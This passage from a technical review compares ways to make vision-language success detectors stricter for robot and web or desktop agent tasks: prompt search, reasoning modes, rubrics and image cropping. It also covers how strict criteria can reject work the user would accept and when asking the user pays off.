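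| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

With each of the four rewritten prompts, the detector rejected every unfinished clip, though only on the demonstrations that guided the search. For the round nut and the stick, the detector accepted almost no successes at first and accepted more with the new prompt. For the square nut, the new prompt made an already strict detector miss 14 of every 15 successes.

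The search preferred that prompt because the scoring formula gives success recall only one hundredth the weight of failure recall. The original prompt scored 0.986 + 0.01 × 0.333 = 0.989, and the new one scored 1 + 0.01 × 0.067 = 1.001. Under this formula, a gain of one percentage point in failure recall offsets a fall in success recall from 100% to zero. With equal weights, the score would be twice the balanced accuracy, and the search would have kept the original prompt for both the can and the square nut.

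The formula can also leave the search stuck on a prompt that makes the detector answer "failure" every time. Such a prompt has a failure recall of 1 and a success recall of 0, so it scores 1.00. A very good prompt that accepts every success and only 2% of failures scores just 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. Once the search has found an always-fail prompt, it will replace it only with one that accepts some successes and fewer than 1% of failures. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the search rarely recovers from this point. They therefore run it ten times, with two different prompt writers and different random starts, and keep the prompt with the highest score. The search did recover in the stick task, where the original prompt already rejected everything.

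Some of the new prompts would puzzle a person. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceives it that way. For the task of closing a box with its cover, two alternative prompts require the box to be off the table, which has nothing to do with whether it is closed. Policies trained with these prompts still succeeded about as often as policies trained with the main one. A prompt can work even if its wording is wrong, as long as the detector's answers match the true outcome in the scenes it is given. The researchers warn that such a prompt could fail if the visual conditions change after they record the demonstrations. A person who reads the prompt before using it could catch a missing container or an irrelevant condition.

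### More reasoning and general rubrics

Stating what the particular task requires helps more than asking for more thought or adding general rules. Andrade and colleagues compared several prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, SR is success recall and FR is failure recall.

| Prompt | Websites: SR | Websites: FR | Desktop: SR | Desktop: FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91% | 44% | 97% | 60% |
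| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Rubric for web tasks | 83% | 53% | – | – |
| Built-in reasoning mode | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
| Self-grounded | 84% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
| Self-grounded, with reasoning mode | 86% | 70% | 91% | 86% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised failure recall by only three points. The model's built-in reasoning mode helped more, especially on desktop tasks, but the self-grounded method did better without it.

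The ordinary prompt already contained general rules that a developer might add to make a detector stricter. It defined success as doing everything necessary to complete the task and instructed the model not to assume that the agent's work was right or wrong. The model still accepted about half of the failures on websites.

The rubric for web tasks came from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. It sorts tasks into three types, such as finding information or changing a page, and describes what to check for each. It caught somewhat more failures than step-by-step reasoning did but rejected more successes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rubric because its judge received only the last screenshot and a list of the agent's actions, while the other judges received a screenshot for every step.

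For robots, the evidence on reasoning is mixed. Memmel and colleagues ran D&A on four Gemini models at low and medium reasoning levels, and three ranked attempts better at the low level. Gumbsch and colleagues found that asking their detector to explain its verdicts led to worse policies in two simulated tasks. Adding a demonstration to the prompt also made the policies worse, and using a larger version of the same model did not clearly improve them. They suspect that a longer prompt makes the job harder for their small model, but this may not be true of the strongest current models.

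### Cropping to the decisive part of the scene

A criterion specifies what to check, but that detail may still be too small or too easy to overlook. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before the verdict. A VLM receives the instruction and four frames from the attempt, and draws one rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. It doesn't receive the outcome, so the rectangle cannot reveal it. The software crops images from fixed cameras to that rectangle, but doesn't crop images from moving cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist. The detector then judges the attempt with its usual prompt.

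Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy on FailBench from 0.773 to 0.797 with Gemini 3 Flash in both roles. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0015), but the net gain was only 63 of 2,166 verdicts. The effect varied widely between sources.

| Source | Full image | Cropped image |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Google robot | 69.3% | 80.0% |
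| RoboArena | 74.0% | 81.0% |
| Robometer, real robots | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| RH20T | 65.5% | 70.1% |
| REASSEMBLE assembly tasks | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Robometer, simulated robots | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Household tasks with edited failures | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Moving items between bins | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Cropping helped most when the workspace was wide and the important object was small. On the assembly tasks, the detector still performed close to chance with cropped images.

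Where cropping lowers the score, it may have removed evidence the detector needed. Half of the edited household failures involve the wrong object, and a rectangle around the object the robot should have moved may exclude the one it did move. For the bins, the evidence may be in two places. The researchers did not test these explanations, and some of the losses could be chance. The bin source has only 13 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them moves its score by almost four points.

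Cropping doesn't always make a detector less lenient. On REFLECT, where every attempt failed, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 13 of 30 failures with full images and 15 with cropped ones. With the same crops, Gemma-4-31B-it's count fell from 11 to 6. On the simulated Google robot, however, cropping helped Gemini by almost 11 points and didn't help Gemma.

The benefit of cropping also depends on how good the rectangle is. Gemma's mean score rose from 0.768 to 0.775 with its own rectangles and to 0.787 with Gemini's. On one set of real robot attempts, Gemma's own rectangles lowered its balanced accuracy from 84% to 73%. A developer should therefore test cropping on their own robot, and could give the detector both the full image and the crop to avoid losing context. None of these experiments tested that combination, or a crop together with a written criterion.

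### When a strict criterion rejects good work

A written criterion commits the detector to one reading of the instruction. If the user meant another, the detector will consistently reject attempts that the user would accept. For example, if the criterion for the drawer requires the whole toy to be below the rim, a soft toy with one ear sticking out fails, even though a user who only wanted a clear table would be satisfied. This rejection counts as correct when errors are measured against the written criterion, so even perfect failure recall would not reveal the problem.

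Rewriting a prompt can easily change what counts as success, as in the mug task from Gumbsch and colleagues, where the instruction is to push a mug under a coffee machine. One rewritten prompt requires the mug to be fully under the machine, while another accepts any overlap between the mug and the area below the spout. The search selected both because they fit the demonstrations, in which the mug presumably ended up well inside the machine. Neither prompt quite requires the mug's opening to be under the spout, where it must be to catch the coffee.

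For RoboReward's five-point benchmark, Memmel and colleagues wrote a rule that separates major requirements from minor ones. Moving the wrong object is a major fault, while leaving the right object slightly too far forward in the correct region is a minor one. This distinction doesn't remove the difficulty, because a few centimetres can decide whether a task such as closing a drawer is done.

A detector can keep both readings available by reporting on each requirement separately. It could record that the toy is touching the drawer, that the gripper has let go and that part of the toy extends past the rim. A user who wants to close the drawer could then reject the attempt, and one who wants a clear table could accept it, without running the detector again.

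### When to ask the user

None of the methods described here lets the detector ask what the user meant. Asking makes sense when the instruction has two plausible readings and the robot's attempts end in states that satisfy only one of them. It doesn't help when something hides the toy, since the user may not have seen it either. Another camera view would be more useful then. A question is also unnecessary for a clear failure, such as the toy held above the drawer.

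The cost rule used earlier for human checks gives a rough guide to when to ask. The costs are again 4 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection and 0.4 for a question. Suppose the toy lies across the drawer's front edge, and there is a 70% chance that the user wants to close the drawer. Accepting the attempt has an expected cost of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. For a single attempt, rejecting it and letting the robot try again therefore has a lower expected cost than asking. Asking would be worthwhile if that chance were between 10% and 60%.

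Asking becomes the better choice when the same instruction applies to many attempts. If the robot makes 200 attempts and one in ten ends with the toy across the edge, rejecting all 20 of those has an expected loss of 20 × 0.3 = 6. Asking one question has a loss of 0.4, and the answer resolves all 20 cases. The best time to ask is therefore usually before a long training run or evaluation, or as soon as the first such case appears.

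Showing people a picture will probably get a more useful answer than asking an abstract question. Few people think about the rim of a drawer when they ask a robot to put a toy away, but most can say whether the toy in a photograph is where they wanted it. The developer can then add the answer to the written criterion and rejudge the earlier recordings against it.
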